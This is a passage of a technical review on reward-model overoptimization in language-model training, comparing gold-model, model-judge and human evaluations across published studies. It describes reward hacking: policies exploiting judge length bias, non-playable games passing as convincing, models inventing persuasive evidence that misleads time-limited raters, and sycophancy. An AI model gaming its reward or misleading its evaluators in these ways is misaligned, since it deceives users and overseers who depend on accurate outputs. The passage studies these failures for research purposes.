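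Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did best. At n = 64 on the Reddit task, they won 90.0% of comparisons with the starting policy according to the T5 judge, against 87.3% for ensembles from one pretraining run and 85.3% for single models. Under reinforcement learning, the judge's scores often fell at high KL for the ensembles from one run but rarely for the more varied ones. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Coste's ensembles also needed a small KL penalty under reinforcement learning.

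Some errors remained even with the most varied ensembles. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose to roughly half, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members. In the human data, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses, so people had shown no preference for them. On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the post. When the researchers rewarded factual consistency in news summaries, the policies wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which is an easy way to avoid errors.

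The researchers' explanation fits a shared error that grows with distance from the training data. Ensembles estimate their uncertainty well on close calls that resemble those data, but farther away all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their agreement can be mistaken for confidence. Ensembles that use less compute may be more prone to this problem. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a design in which several small scoring layers share one network. It cites a comparison in which ensembles resisted reward hacking better when each member had its own low-rank adaptation, a small set of extra trained weights.

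### A gold model that is harsher than people

Gold-model errors can also exaggerate overoptimization. If a policy writes in a style that was rare in the gold model's training comparisons, the gold model may give low scores to responses that people like. If the gold and human columns in the length example were swapped, gold reward would peak at 2 nats while responses would keep improving by human judgment up to 12.5 nats, so a developer who trusted the gold curve would stop optimizing much too early.

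A milder version of this effect can occur even if the gold model has no aversion to unfamiliar text. Suppose gold = h + t and proxy = h + e, where h is human value with a variance of 1, t is a gold-model error that the proxy did not learn, and e is the proxy's own error, with a variance of 0.5 for each error. Selecting responses that score one standard deviation above average on the proxy then raises human value by 0.82 of its standard deviation, but raises the gold score by only 0.67 of its own. Gao and colleagues scaled gold scores to a variance of 1, so their curves would show the smaller gain. Part of the proxy's apparent failure would be that it did not copy quirks people don't care about. An error like t lowers the gold curve without bending it. For the gold score to fall while human value does not, t would have to become steadily more negative as optimization continues.

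For a large proxy, the errors it shares with the gold model probably matter more than errors of its own, because it learns more of the gold model's quirks, along with its sound judgments, than a small proxy does. If so, gold-model experiments underestimate how well small proxies hold up under human judgment and overestimate how well large ones do, and the benefit of a larger reward model would be smaller under human judgment than the scaling laws imply. This is an inference from the two Gaussian examples, and the evidence from Stiennon and Eisenstein bears only on the claim about large proxies.

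### Rating synthetic policies with people

Human ratings of policies from a gold-model experiment would settle the direction and size of the error. AlpacaFarm provides a single point of this kind, the policy that gained ten points with simulated annotators and nothing with crowdworkers. Measuring a whole curve would take four steps:

1. Train proxies on a gold model's labels, as Coste and colleagues did with openly available models, and optimize policies to several KL distances.
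2. Pair each policy's responses with the starting policy's responses to the same prompts.
3. Have the gold model and human raters judge the same pairs.
4. Plot both win rates against KL divergence.

The two curves would differ in height even if the gold model were perfect, because human inconsistency pulls win rates toward 50%. That inconsistency doesn't move the peak, so the comparison should focus on where each curve peaks. Researchers could also have people judge pairs of responses from the starting policy, to measure how often human judgments match the gold model's before any optimization. If that agreement fell as KL grew, it would suggest that the gold model's error was growing, though some of the fall could come from the responses becoming more alike. Pairing each optimized response with one from the starting policy limits that problem.

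A large shared error would be cheap to detect. In the length example at 8 nats, the gold model would choose the optimized response almost every time, while people would split evenly. A hundred human judgments would have a standard error of five percentage points, which is small enough to show the difference, and would cost about $30 at AlpacaFarm's prices. Locating the two peaks precisely would cost as much as measuring any other human-rated curve.

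The same study could include a second gold model with different pretraining and different human comparisons. If its scores followed the human ratings more closely than the first model's, later researchers could use it as an inexpensive check. If both gold models' scores kept rising after the human ratings began to fall, adding more reward models to the evaluation would not help.

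## Model judges and human raters on optimized policies

A model judge may catch some of the errors that gold and proxy models share, because it usually wasn't trained on the gold model's labels. Since 2023, researchers have often used judges to avoid paying people to compare finished policies. But judges also make mistakes, and how much those matter depends on what a study uses the judge for.

### Agreement, ranking and level

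Suppose people and a model judge compare policies A and B on the same prompts. People choose A and the judge chooses B on a share u of the prompts, and the reverse happens on a share v. The judge then agrees with people on 1 − u − v of the prompts, and its win rate for A differs from the human win rate by v − u.

The error in a judge's win rate depends on how far its disagreements with human raters lean one way, not just on how many there are. A judge that disagrees with people on 30% of prompts could match the human win rate exactly if the disagreements split evenly, or miss it by 30 points if they all favor the same policy. It could also get every win rate wrong and still rank the policies correctly, if its error is about the same size and in the same direction for all of them.

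A judge can reliably locate the peak of an optimization curve only if its bias, v − u, stays constant as training continues. If the judge always scores ten points too high, the whole curve is too high but the peak is in the right place. The peak appears too late if the bias grows with optimization.

### GPT-4 and people on the same summaries

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), a method that trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4 to judge most of their results and ran a human study to check its judgments. Twenty-five volunteers, mostly Stanford computer science students, each compared 25 pairs of Reddit summaries. One summary in each pair came from a PPO policy that always chose the most probable next token (temperature 0). The other came from DPO, the supervised starting model, or the same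 PPO policy sampled much more randomly (temperature 1).

The researchers tried two GPT-4 prompts. In the simple prompt, they asked which summary better covered the important points, and in the concise prompt, they also told GPT-4 to penalize irrelevant detail.

| | DPO | Starting model | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate against PPO at temperature 0, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
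| Same, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Same, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Agreement with people, simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement with people, concise prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement between people | 65% | not measured | 87% |

In the DPO column, the model judge agreed with people more often with the simple prompt than with the concise prompt, and more often than people agreed with one another. With the simple prompt, it still ranked DPO slightly behind PPO, while people ranked DPO clearly ahead. With the concise prompt, the judge disagreed with people more often, but the errors in each direction nearly cancelled out. By the arithmetic above, it favoured PPO against the human choice on about 18% of judgments and DPO on about 15%, compared with about 20% and 10% with the simple prompt.

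Rafailov and colleagues chose the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were closer to those from human raters. They had noticed that the simple prompt favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The choice was sensible, but they used the same human data to select the prompt and to validate it, so the match probably overstates the agreement a little.

The comparison with the starting model is the most relevant to overoptimization. People preferred the PPO policy to the starting model 57% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 68% of the time with the concise prompt and 73% with the simple one, overstating the improvement by 11 to 16 points. If the published rates all cover the same 122 judgments, even the smaller gap is more than 2.5 standard errors. The two policies also used slightly different sampling temperatures, so optimization may not explain the whole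 gap.

High agreement can also come from an easy comparison. Cohen's κ corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that two judges would reach if each kept its overall win rate but ignored the individual items:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

With the concise prompt, the model judge agreed with human raters on 85% of judgments about PPO at temperature 1 and 67% of those about DPO. Chance agreement is 75% for PPO and 51% for DPO, so κ is 0.40 and 0.33. Most of the 18-point difference in agreement arises because the PPO comparison had an obvious winner.

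Rafailov and colleagues also plotted GPT-4 win rates over the course of DPO training on a dialogue task, and asked whether a slight decline was overoptimization. The volunteers judged only finished summarization policies, so the human study did not test GPT-4's judgments on that curve. One dialogue example in the paper suggests caution about those judgments. Asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO policy gave the correct answer, nine, in a long, confused response, while the reference response was "11". GPT-4 preferred the reference and called it accurate.

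### People as judges of policies trained on model labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared policies trained on human labels with policies trained on AI labels, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The policies were small versions of Google's PaLM 2, and the AI labels came from a larger PaLM 2 model. Human raters ranked several policies' responses to the same prompt, with no ties allowed. Across all the experiments, they judged about 2,000 sets of responses, with three raters per set.

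The researchers also tried two designs that use less compute. In one, the labels came from a PaLM 2 model the same size as the policy. In the other, a model of that size scored each response from 1 to 10 during training, with no reward model. The last column gives the estimated win rate if both summaries were equally long, based on a logistic regression on the ratio of their lengths.

| Comparison on Reddit summaries | Human win rate | Adjusted for length |
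|---|---|---|
| Model labels against starting model | 71% | 59% |
| Human labels against starting model | 73% | 61% |
| Model labels against human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Labels from a model of the policy's size against starting model | 68% | 59% |
| Direct scoring against starting model | 74% | 65% |

On helpful dialogue, the policy trained on model labels beat the starting model 63% of the time, and the policy trained on human labels beat it 64% of the time. For harmlessness, raters judged each response separately. They rated 88% of responses harmless for the policy trained on model labels, 76% for the one trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the study as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarization and dialogue.

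"Match" here means within about five points. Lee and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 for the difference between 71% and 68%, which implies a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the other comparisons were about as precise, the true gap between model and human labels, measured at two points, could be as large as five. AlpacaFarm found a gap of that size between GPT-4's and crowdworkers' labels, so the two studies hardly conflict.

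Reward models' accuracy on single comparisons poorly predicted how people rated the final policies. The reward model trained on human labels predicted 79.3% of held-out human choices between summaries, and the one trained on model labels predicted 74.2%, yet raters found the resulting policies equally good. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained reward models on model labels produced with two different prompts. People preferred the policy trained with the less accurate reward model (74.2% against 77.9%).

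The study's human ratings are weaker evidence about overoptimization than they seem, because people saw only one checkpoint from each run. The researchers picked four checkpoints with high reward on validation prompts. They then used an off-the-shelf language model to estimate how often each beat the starting model, read a dozen examples themselves, and kept the best checkpoint. If the language model favored the same responses as the reward model, the researchers could have chosen a checkpoint from after human ratings peaked, and the raters would have had no earlier checkpoint to compare it with.

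Trained policies often ended a summary with extra periods or spaces, possibly because of reward hacking. The researchers also deleted these automatically before the raters saw the summaries. This let raters concentrate on the content, but it means the win rates describe the cleaned output. Several summaries from the policy trained on model labels still ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post had asked nothing of the kind, which resembles the pleas for help in Stiennon's 250-nat summaries.

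### When developers optimize against the judge

On AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard that grew out of AlpacaFarm, a judge's bias became a problem only after people began to optimize for it. GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, and the model's score is its win rate. The designers had left the judge's preference for long answers uncorrected because human raters had shown a similar preference. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that use of the leaderboard later revealed that AI systems could exploit this bias in ways that probably would not work on human raters.

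The effect is easy to produce with a prompt. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%, and it fell to 22.9% when they told the model to be concise.

Their correction is a logistic regression fitted to the judge's verdicts. The log-odds that the judge prefers a model's answer are a sum of three terms:

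model quality + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction difficulty

The tanh function levels off at 1, so each additional word counts for less once an answer is much longer than the baseline's. The corrected win rate is the regression's prediction with the length difference set to zero. After the correction, the three versions of the baseline model scored 41.9%, 50.0% and 51.6%.

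Dubois and colleagues had no new human ratings of the models, so they checked the correction against Chatbot Arena rankings. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). These correlations imply that a typical model was almost four places from its Arena rank before the correction and about two places after it.

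The judge's raw win rates had a correlation of 0.94 with human judgments, despite a large error on optimized models. After the correction for answer length, the models that fell furthest in rank were openly available ones trained on preferences. One Mistral-based model, which combined DPO with best-of-16 sampling, had a raw win rate of 34.9%, compared with 15.8% for a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and its answers were more than twice as long. The correction put both models at about 30%, and GPT-4 gained 20 places on the leaderboard.

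Dubois and colleagues treat this as consistent with developers having exploited the judge's length bias. It could partly be an artifact, because the regression removes all of the benefit of length, including any that readers value. The correction can also be gamed. When the researchers cut most GPT-4 answers to a few characters and left only the strong ones intact, the ordinary win rate was 3.7% but the corrected rate was 25.9%. Regularizing the length term lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

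The choice of judge affected scores more than rankings. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large ranked five models in the same order, but Mistral Large's own win rate was 32.7%, 28.2% and 45.5% under the three judges, respectively. A curve that changed judges partway through would be meaningless, and win rates from different studies can be compared only if the studies used the same judge, prompt and baseline.

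### A grader inside the training run and a judge outside it

A policy learns to exploit the particular mistakes of the judge that supplies its reward, so an outside judge is a more independent check. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of judge, then human raters. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, to write plans for research goals taken from published papers. A frozen copy of the starting model graded each plan against a ten-item rubric written for that goal. The reward was the share of items satisfied, with a penalty for plans over 750 words.

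The frozen copy's grades rose throughout training. Grades from Claude Sonnet 4, which had no part in the reward, rose with them at first but began to diverge at around step 120. Goel and colleagues noticed that later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. They kept the checkpoint from step 100. Their run therefore has a proxy curve and an independent curve, as in a gold-model experiment, with Claude in place of the gold model.

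The researchers left human evaluation until the end because it was expensive. Twenty-five machine learning experts, who had supplied none of the training labels, compared plans from the starting model and the step-100 model for 100 research goals. Three experts judged the plans for each goal and had 45 minutes each, or 225 hours in total. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70.0% of judgments (±5.3 points).

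The experts also confirmed a problem that Claude had identified during training, which shows that an overall win rate can keep rising while a quality people care about declines. As training went on, Claude gave the model lower grades for cost and effort, while the frozen copy gave it higher ones. In the experts' comparisons, the trained model won only 36.4% of the time on feasibility, which included avoiding unnecessary complexity. It won 43.7% on clarity and 77.1% on meeting the goal's requirements.

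Three model judges also chose between pairs of plans, and Goel and colleagues compared each judge's choices with the majority choice of the three experts. The last column gives the trained model's win rate according to each judge over all 685 machine learning test goals.

| Judge | Agreement with expert majority | κ | Win rate of trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.3% | 0.44 | 62.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 | 80.0% |
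| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 0.08 | 51.8% |

GPT-5 matched the experts 75.3% of the time, which may be only about a point better than always picking the trained plan. If GPT-5 and Gemini chose the trained plan about as often on the 100 goals as on the full test set, their κ values both imply that the expert majority preferred it on about 74% of goals. A judge that always picked the trained plan would then match the experts as often as Gemini did, but its κ would be zero. GPT-5's κ of 0.44 shows that it agreed with the experts more than its overall preference for trained plans would explain, which is hard to see from the raw percentage.

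The experts may not have agreed much about individual goals either. All three preferred the trained plan on 31 goals and the original plan on 2. If each expert had chosen the trained plan 70% of the time regardless of the goal, we would expect about 34 and 3. Tied scores may have reduced the number of unanimous verdicts, so this evidence is only suggestive. Still, low agreement with experts need not mean the judge is inaccurate, and whether it gets the overall direction right is a fairer test.

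On that test, GPT-5's and Gemini's preferences matched the experts', while Claude showed almost no preference. This is a concern because the researchers had used Claude to choose the checkpoint and compare training methods. But Claude had graded plans against rubrics during development, and here it chose between two plans, so a poor result on this task doesn't prove that it failed at the other.

Outside machine learning, no experts rated the plans, and the model judges disagreed about whether training helped. On research goals from recent preprints in eight subjects, the trained model won 55.9% of comparisons judged by GPT-5, 64.8% by Gemini and 29.3% by Claude, an average of 50%. When the same models graded plans against rubrics, scores clearly improved in every field. Without human ratings, whether training appears to have helped depends on the judge and the judging method.

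Some faults can be detected without a judge's opinion. *CogEvol* (2026), a company report on models that generate interactive teaching pages, describes a checkpoint that had learned to make games that looked convincing but could not be played. The developers added an automatic test that runs each page and checks whether its controls respond. On games, the exploited checkpoint scored 18.8 out of 100 under this test, and the released model scored 57.6. Human testers found 25% of pages unusable before the fix and 10% after it. This drop could be chance because the samples were small; the report gives denominators of 24 and 30 for a related failure. Few people could judge whether a research plan is sound as quickly as these testers could detect a dead button.

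### Agreement before and after optimization

If a judge's errors grow as a policy learns to exploit them, the judge should agree with people less on the optimized policy than on the starting one. Goel and colleagues had experts and model judges mark which rubric items each plan satisfied, for both the starting model and the trained model. The pass rates below are calculated from the published agreement rates and the share of passing and failing items that each judge identified correctly.

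| | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Items passed by expert majority | 78% | 84% |
| Items passed by GPT-5 | 18% | 25% |
| Items passed by Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 29% |
| Items passed by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41% | 40% |
| κ with experts, GPT-5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| κ with experts, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| κ with experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The model judges were much stricter and had far lower pass rates than the experts, who passed an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. The models agreed with the experts on 39% to 59% of items, so marking every item as satisfied would have matched the experts better than any of the three did. Two of the judges still detected the improvement in the trained plans, with pass rates rising by 8 points under GPT-5 and 4 or 5 under Claude, compared with 6 under the experts. Gemini's pass rate did not improve, although it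 had strongly preferred the trained plans in pairwise comparisons.

There is little evidence here that optimization made the judges less reliable. κ fell for Claude and Gemini, as expected under overoptimization, but κ also falls when one answer becomes more common, and the experts' pass rate rose from 78% to 84%. If each judge had been exactly as accurate on passing and failing items as it was with the starting model, that rise alone would have lowered κ to about 0.07 for GPT-5, 0.12 for Claude and 0.20 for Gemini. On the trained model, κ was slightly higher than this for GPT-5 and Claude, and lower only for Gemini.

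The result covers only mild optimization, because the experts rated the checkpoint that the researchers had chosen to avoid the divergence. Rating plans from step 200 in the same way would show whether Claude's grades and the experts' grades both fall once the frozen copy becomes unreliable. Based on the time spent in the original study, that would take up to another 225 hours of expert time.

The DPO study's result, on a different task, is less reassuring. GPT-4 overstated a PPO policy's advantage over its starting model by at least 11 points. The comparison of rubric items was unlikely to show such an effect, because the researchers limited the length of the plans and asked the judges about specific requirements. A judge that only chooses the better of two summaries has more opportunity to reward a policy's style.

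### Ladders of checkpoints

A model judge can also compare checkpoints from the same run, and researchers can convert the results into Elo scores, as Bai and colleagues did with crowdworkers' choices. The resulting curve looks like a human-rated one and costs far less to produce, but a small bias in each comparison can add up across checkpoints.

Suppose a run has six checkpoints, and people prefer each one to the previous one 60%, 55%, 50%, 45% and 40% of the time. The judge slightly favors whatever training is increasing, such as length, so its figures are 63%, 59%, 54%, 49% and 44%. These numbers are invented and assume a constant bias of about 0.15 in the log-odds.

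| Checkpoint | Elo from people | Elo from judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 69 | 96 |
| 2 | 104 | 156 |
| 3 | 104 | 182 |
| 4 | 69 | 174 |
| 5 | 0 | 130 |

The judge's ratings rise and then fall, as gold-model curves do. They peak at checkpoint 3, which people like no better than checkpoint 2. The judge's more serious error is to rate the last checkpoint 130 points above the starting model, although people would find the two equally good. A developer who relied on the judge only to check that the final model was better than the original would therefore ship a model that was no improvement.

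A small human study should compare checkpoints that are far apart, because finding this bias between neighbouring checkpoints takes many more judgments. By Lee's formula for 90% power, distinguishing a human win rate of 50% from the judge's 54% on neighbouring checkpoints takes about 1,900 judgments. Comparing the last checkpoint directly with the first takes only about 80, because the accumulated bias has raised the judge's implied win rate to 68%. Some of the judgments should compare the judge's preferred checkpoint with a much earlier one, since a bias that grew and then reversed could cancel out by the last checkpoint, leaving the ladder wrong in the middle even if the results match at the two ends.

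## When human raters are themselves misled

Checking a gold model or a model judge against people treats the people's choices as correct, so it misses the gap between the labels and what the labelers actually want, which Gao and colleagues called their main limitation. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A human-rated curve contains errors like this at every point, so whether the gold-model results hold under human judgment depends on whether that means the labels people give or what they actually want.

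Three targets are worth keeping apart:

- **A quick preference** is the response that a rater picks after a minute or so. AlpacaFarm's pay allowed crowdworkers about that long.
- **A careful judgment** is what a qualified person concludes with enough time and the right sources. The experts who compared research plans for Goel and colleagues worked this way.
- **A checkable fact** doesn't depend on the rater at all. A program either passes its tests or fails them.

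Developers mostly collect quick preferences and hope to improve all three. AlpacaFarm's PPO policy, for example, won more comparisons without clearly becoming more accurate.

### Approval and correctness before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured quick judgments and checkable facts on the same outputs. They used two tasks with known answers:

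1. In question answering, the policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Three to five people without a time limit had settled the correct answer.
2. In programming, the policy wrote a Python program. The program counted as correct if it passed every test for the problem, 34 on average.

The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO. For question answering they tried two reward models, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question. For programming they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they based the reward on a pilot study in which raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts,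 close to the 0.63 correlation between raters.

Wen and colleagues screened their raters and paid them more for correct verdicts. For question answering, they hired 45 people through Upwork and kept the 35 who did well enough in training, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 students with Python experience. Raters had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. They judged 250 outputs from each policy without knowing which policy had written them. An output counted as approved if the rater was more than 50% confident it was correct.

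| | Question answering, general reward model | Question answering, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| Implied change in the share of outputs that were wrong and approved | +9 points | +11 points | +14 points |
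| Implied change in the share that were right and approved | 0 | −5 points | 0 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper about sudden changes in trained policies, reports a change of −1.8 points for the general reward model.

The last two rows follow from the published figures. Raters make errors by approving wrong outputs and by rejecting right ones. Adding the approval rate to the error rate therefore counts the wrong approved outputs twice and the right outputs once, so

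share wrong and approved = (approval + error rate − correctness) / 2

If correctness fell by 1.8 points in the first column and did not change in the other two, the whole gain in approval came from wrong outputs in every setting. With the task-specific reward model, raters also approved fewer right answers, and their final error rate was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The changes in approval are less certain than the changes in error rates. If the 250 judgments of each policy were a simple random sample, the difference between two approval rates would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the 6-point gain could be noise. This estimate is rough because the researchers sampled some kinds of question more heavily and reweighted the results. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, and a paired test gave p-values of 0.003 for both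 question-answering settings and 0.049 for programming.

The trained policies did not benefit from lazier judging either. Programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the starting policy's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In one example, the trained policy's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones, while the starting policy's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the official ones. The trained policy wrote less modular code, which led raters to rely on tests instead of reading the program. In question answering, both policies invented evidence, but raters found the trained policy's invented evidence more convincing and its arguments more consistent.

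### Why the ratings would show no decline

The approval rate depends on correctness c, the rate t at which raters approve right outputs, and the rate f at which they approve wrong ones:

approval = c × t + (1 − c) × f

With the general reward model, the pre-training figures and a starting accuracy of about 52% imply that raters approved roughly 65% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones. If correctness had then fallen by 10 points and nothing else had changed, approval would have fallen by only 1.8 points. Detecting a drop that small with 80% power takes about 12,000 judgments per policy. A 3-point rise in the approval of wrong answers would have cancelled the drop, and the measured rise was 23.5 points.

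A developer who plotted approval against optimization would therefore have seen an improvement. Wen and colleagues had raters evaluate only the starting and final policies, so approval could have peaked in between, but we could infer little about correctness even from a peak. Human ratings fall when optimization damages something that raters can detect in the time they have. Labelers could see at a glance that the summaries from Stiennon's 250-nat policy were bad, but few people could tell that a quotation from a long passage was invented, because reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes at ordinary speed and the raters had three minutes.

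Gao and colleagues warned that their scaling laws might break down once policies can actively manipulate the proxy. Wen's result does not require that much capability. If training rewards whatever persuades a hurried reader, a 7-billion-parameter model can become more persuasive without any plan to deceive.

### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues presented their setup as a standard training pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, after examining and rerunning the code. They found two major problems in the question-answering experiments. The code cut the passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The policy usually lacked the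 information to find the right answer, and the reward model lacked the information to identify it, so persuasion was almost the only way to earn a higher reward. In the rerun, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment for the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read longer texts. They also gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before answering.

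| Setup | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 52% | about 50% |
| Full passages, newer model, reasoning | 49% | 72% |

When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall. The full passage therefore accounts for most of the gain. The small decline in the original run may have depended on the older model or on the missing reasoning step.

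The original team replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, arguing that truncation is common in popular training software. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters can't check a long document against every answer. The critics objected that the original paper mentions neither choice.

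The critique substantially weakens the claim that ordinary training has this effect, but it covers only one of the three settings, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also found truncated prompts in the programming task, though they would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect there. The raters' mistakes are still evidence about raters, because people with relevant experience and a financial incentive to be right approved more wrong answers after the policy was trained, whatever had made it persuasive. Based on the replication, ratings and correctness are likely to diverge when the policy can't earn more reward by being right.

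### Confident answers

Errors of this kind exist in human labels before any optimization. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of 900 outputs from 1 to 5 and another group mark ten types of error in the same outputs. Their regression of the overall scores on the error types found that refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors and misstatements of information given in the request lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to penalize refusals more than falsehoods.

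The researchers next varied the tone of the answers with hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively. Since tone might change the true number of mistakes, they checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. Compared with these checks, crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer was assertive. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

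Across all outputs, assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68. Better answers may also sound more assertive, so this correlation alone doesn't show that raters reward tone. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is stronger evidence, although they knew their hypothesis and put the word "experts" in quotation marks when describing themselves. They also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained on a lot of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received the same quality scores. This fits the idea that optimization increases assertiveness, but the models differed in many other ways.

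### Agreeable answers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied another feature that people may reward too much: sycophancy, or seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistake. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public helpfulness data on 23 features, then used these features to predict which response people had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. However, no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful responses, so training on these data pushes a policy both towards and away from sycophancy.

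Optimization against a real reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues applied best-of-n, with up to 32 samples (2.5 nats of KL divergence), using the reward model that helped train Anthropic's Claude 2. That reward model had learned from both human and AI judgments. Larger n made the policy less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. It remained more sycophantic than a policy optimized against the same reward model with an added request for truthful answers. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, by contrast, the policy repeated users' mistakes about poems more often, and its feedback on a text depended more on whether the user liked the text.

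The researchers also tested much stronger selection. For 266 common misconceptions, they prompted a policy to agree with the user and drew 4,096 responses, which corresponds to 7.3 nats. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the responses that the reward model selected were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a selector that always preferred a truthful response. More optimization with the real reward model did reduce sycophancy, but much less than the truthful selector did.

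Crowdworkers also compared convincing sycophantic responses with corrections that explained the mistake. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The crowdworkers did not hold the false beliefs, and the researchers barred them from using the internet. Users who hold a false belief might be more easily flattered, while raters with a search engine might do better.

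Later work partly supports the link to training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 versions of models from five families. The tendency to give up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training and present in every version after it. Post-training includes imitating written examples as well as optimizing for preferences, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of human ratings. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that research on sycophancy does not evaluate how people perceive the responses. A measured rise in agreement therefore doesn't establish that it misled raters.

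*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a pattern closer to Wen's. After preference training, the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating rose by 48% to more than 80%, while four kinds of misleading language became more common. On a separate set of political questions, vague wording increased by 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%. The evaluator's ratings are evidence about human judgment only to the extent that people would rate the responses the same way.

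OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, is a less controlled example from a commercial product. OpenAI withdrew the update after users complained of flattery. According to OpenAI, the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had been concerned about its tone and style, though they had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode, adds that the positive user results persuaded the company to go ahead. OpenAI also acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. The company had acted on users' quick preferences over the testers' more careful judgment.

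### Better conditions for raters

These studies' results may partly reflect bad working conditions, and raters with more time, training or help might make fewer mistakes. Labelers agreed with researchers far more often in OpenAI's closely supervised summarization project than in the one before it. Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, many examples and a knowledgeable group of annotators could reduce some of the bias they found.

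In the study by Wen and colleagues, programming raters had ten minutes and could run the code, and they started with a lower error rate than the question-answering raters. Their error rate still rose by 14.4 points, because the reward was modeled on the simple tests that such raters write. This suggests that a tool protects raters less once the policy has trained against the same kind of check. Tests that differ from the reward should remain more reliable under optimization, though the study did not try them.

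Adding raters can make the combined judgment less accurate, because a majority vote amplifies any mistake that most raters make. Suppose five people judge each answer independently, every answer is equally hard, and the majority decides. Before the language model was trained with the task-specific reward model, raters had a 42.9% error rate, at which the majority would be wrong 37% of the time. After training, their error rate was 58.5%, at which the majority would be wrong 66% of the time.

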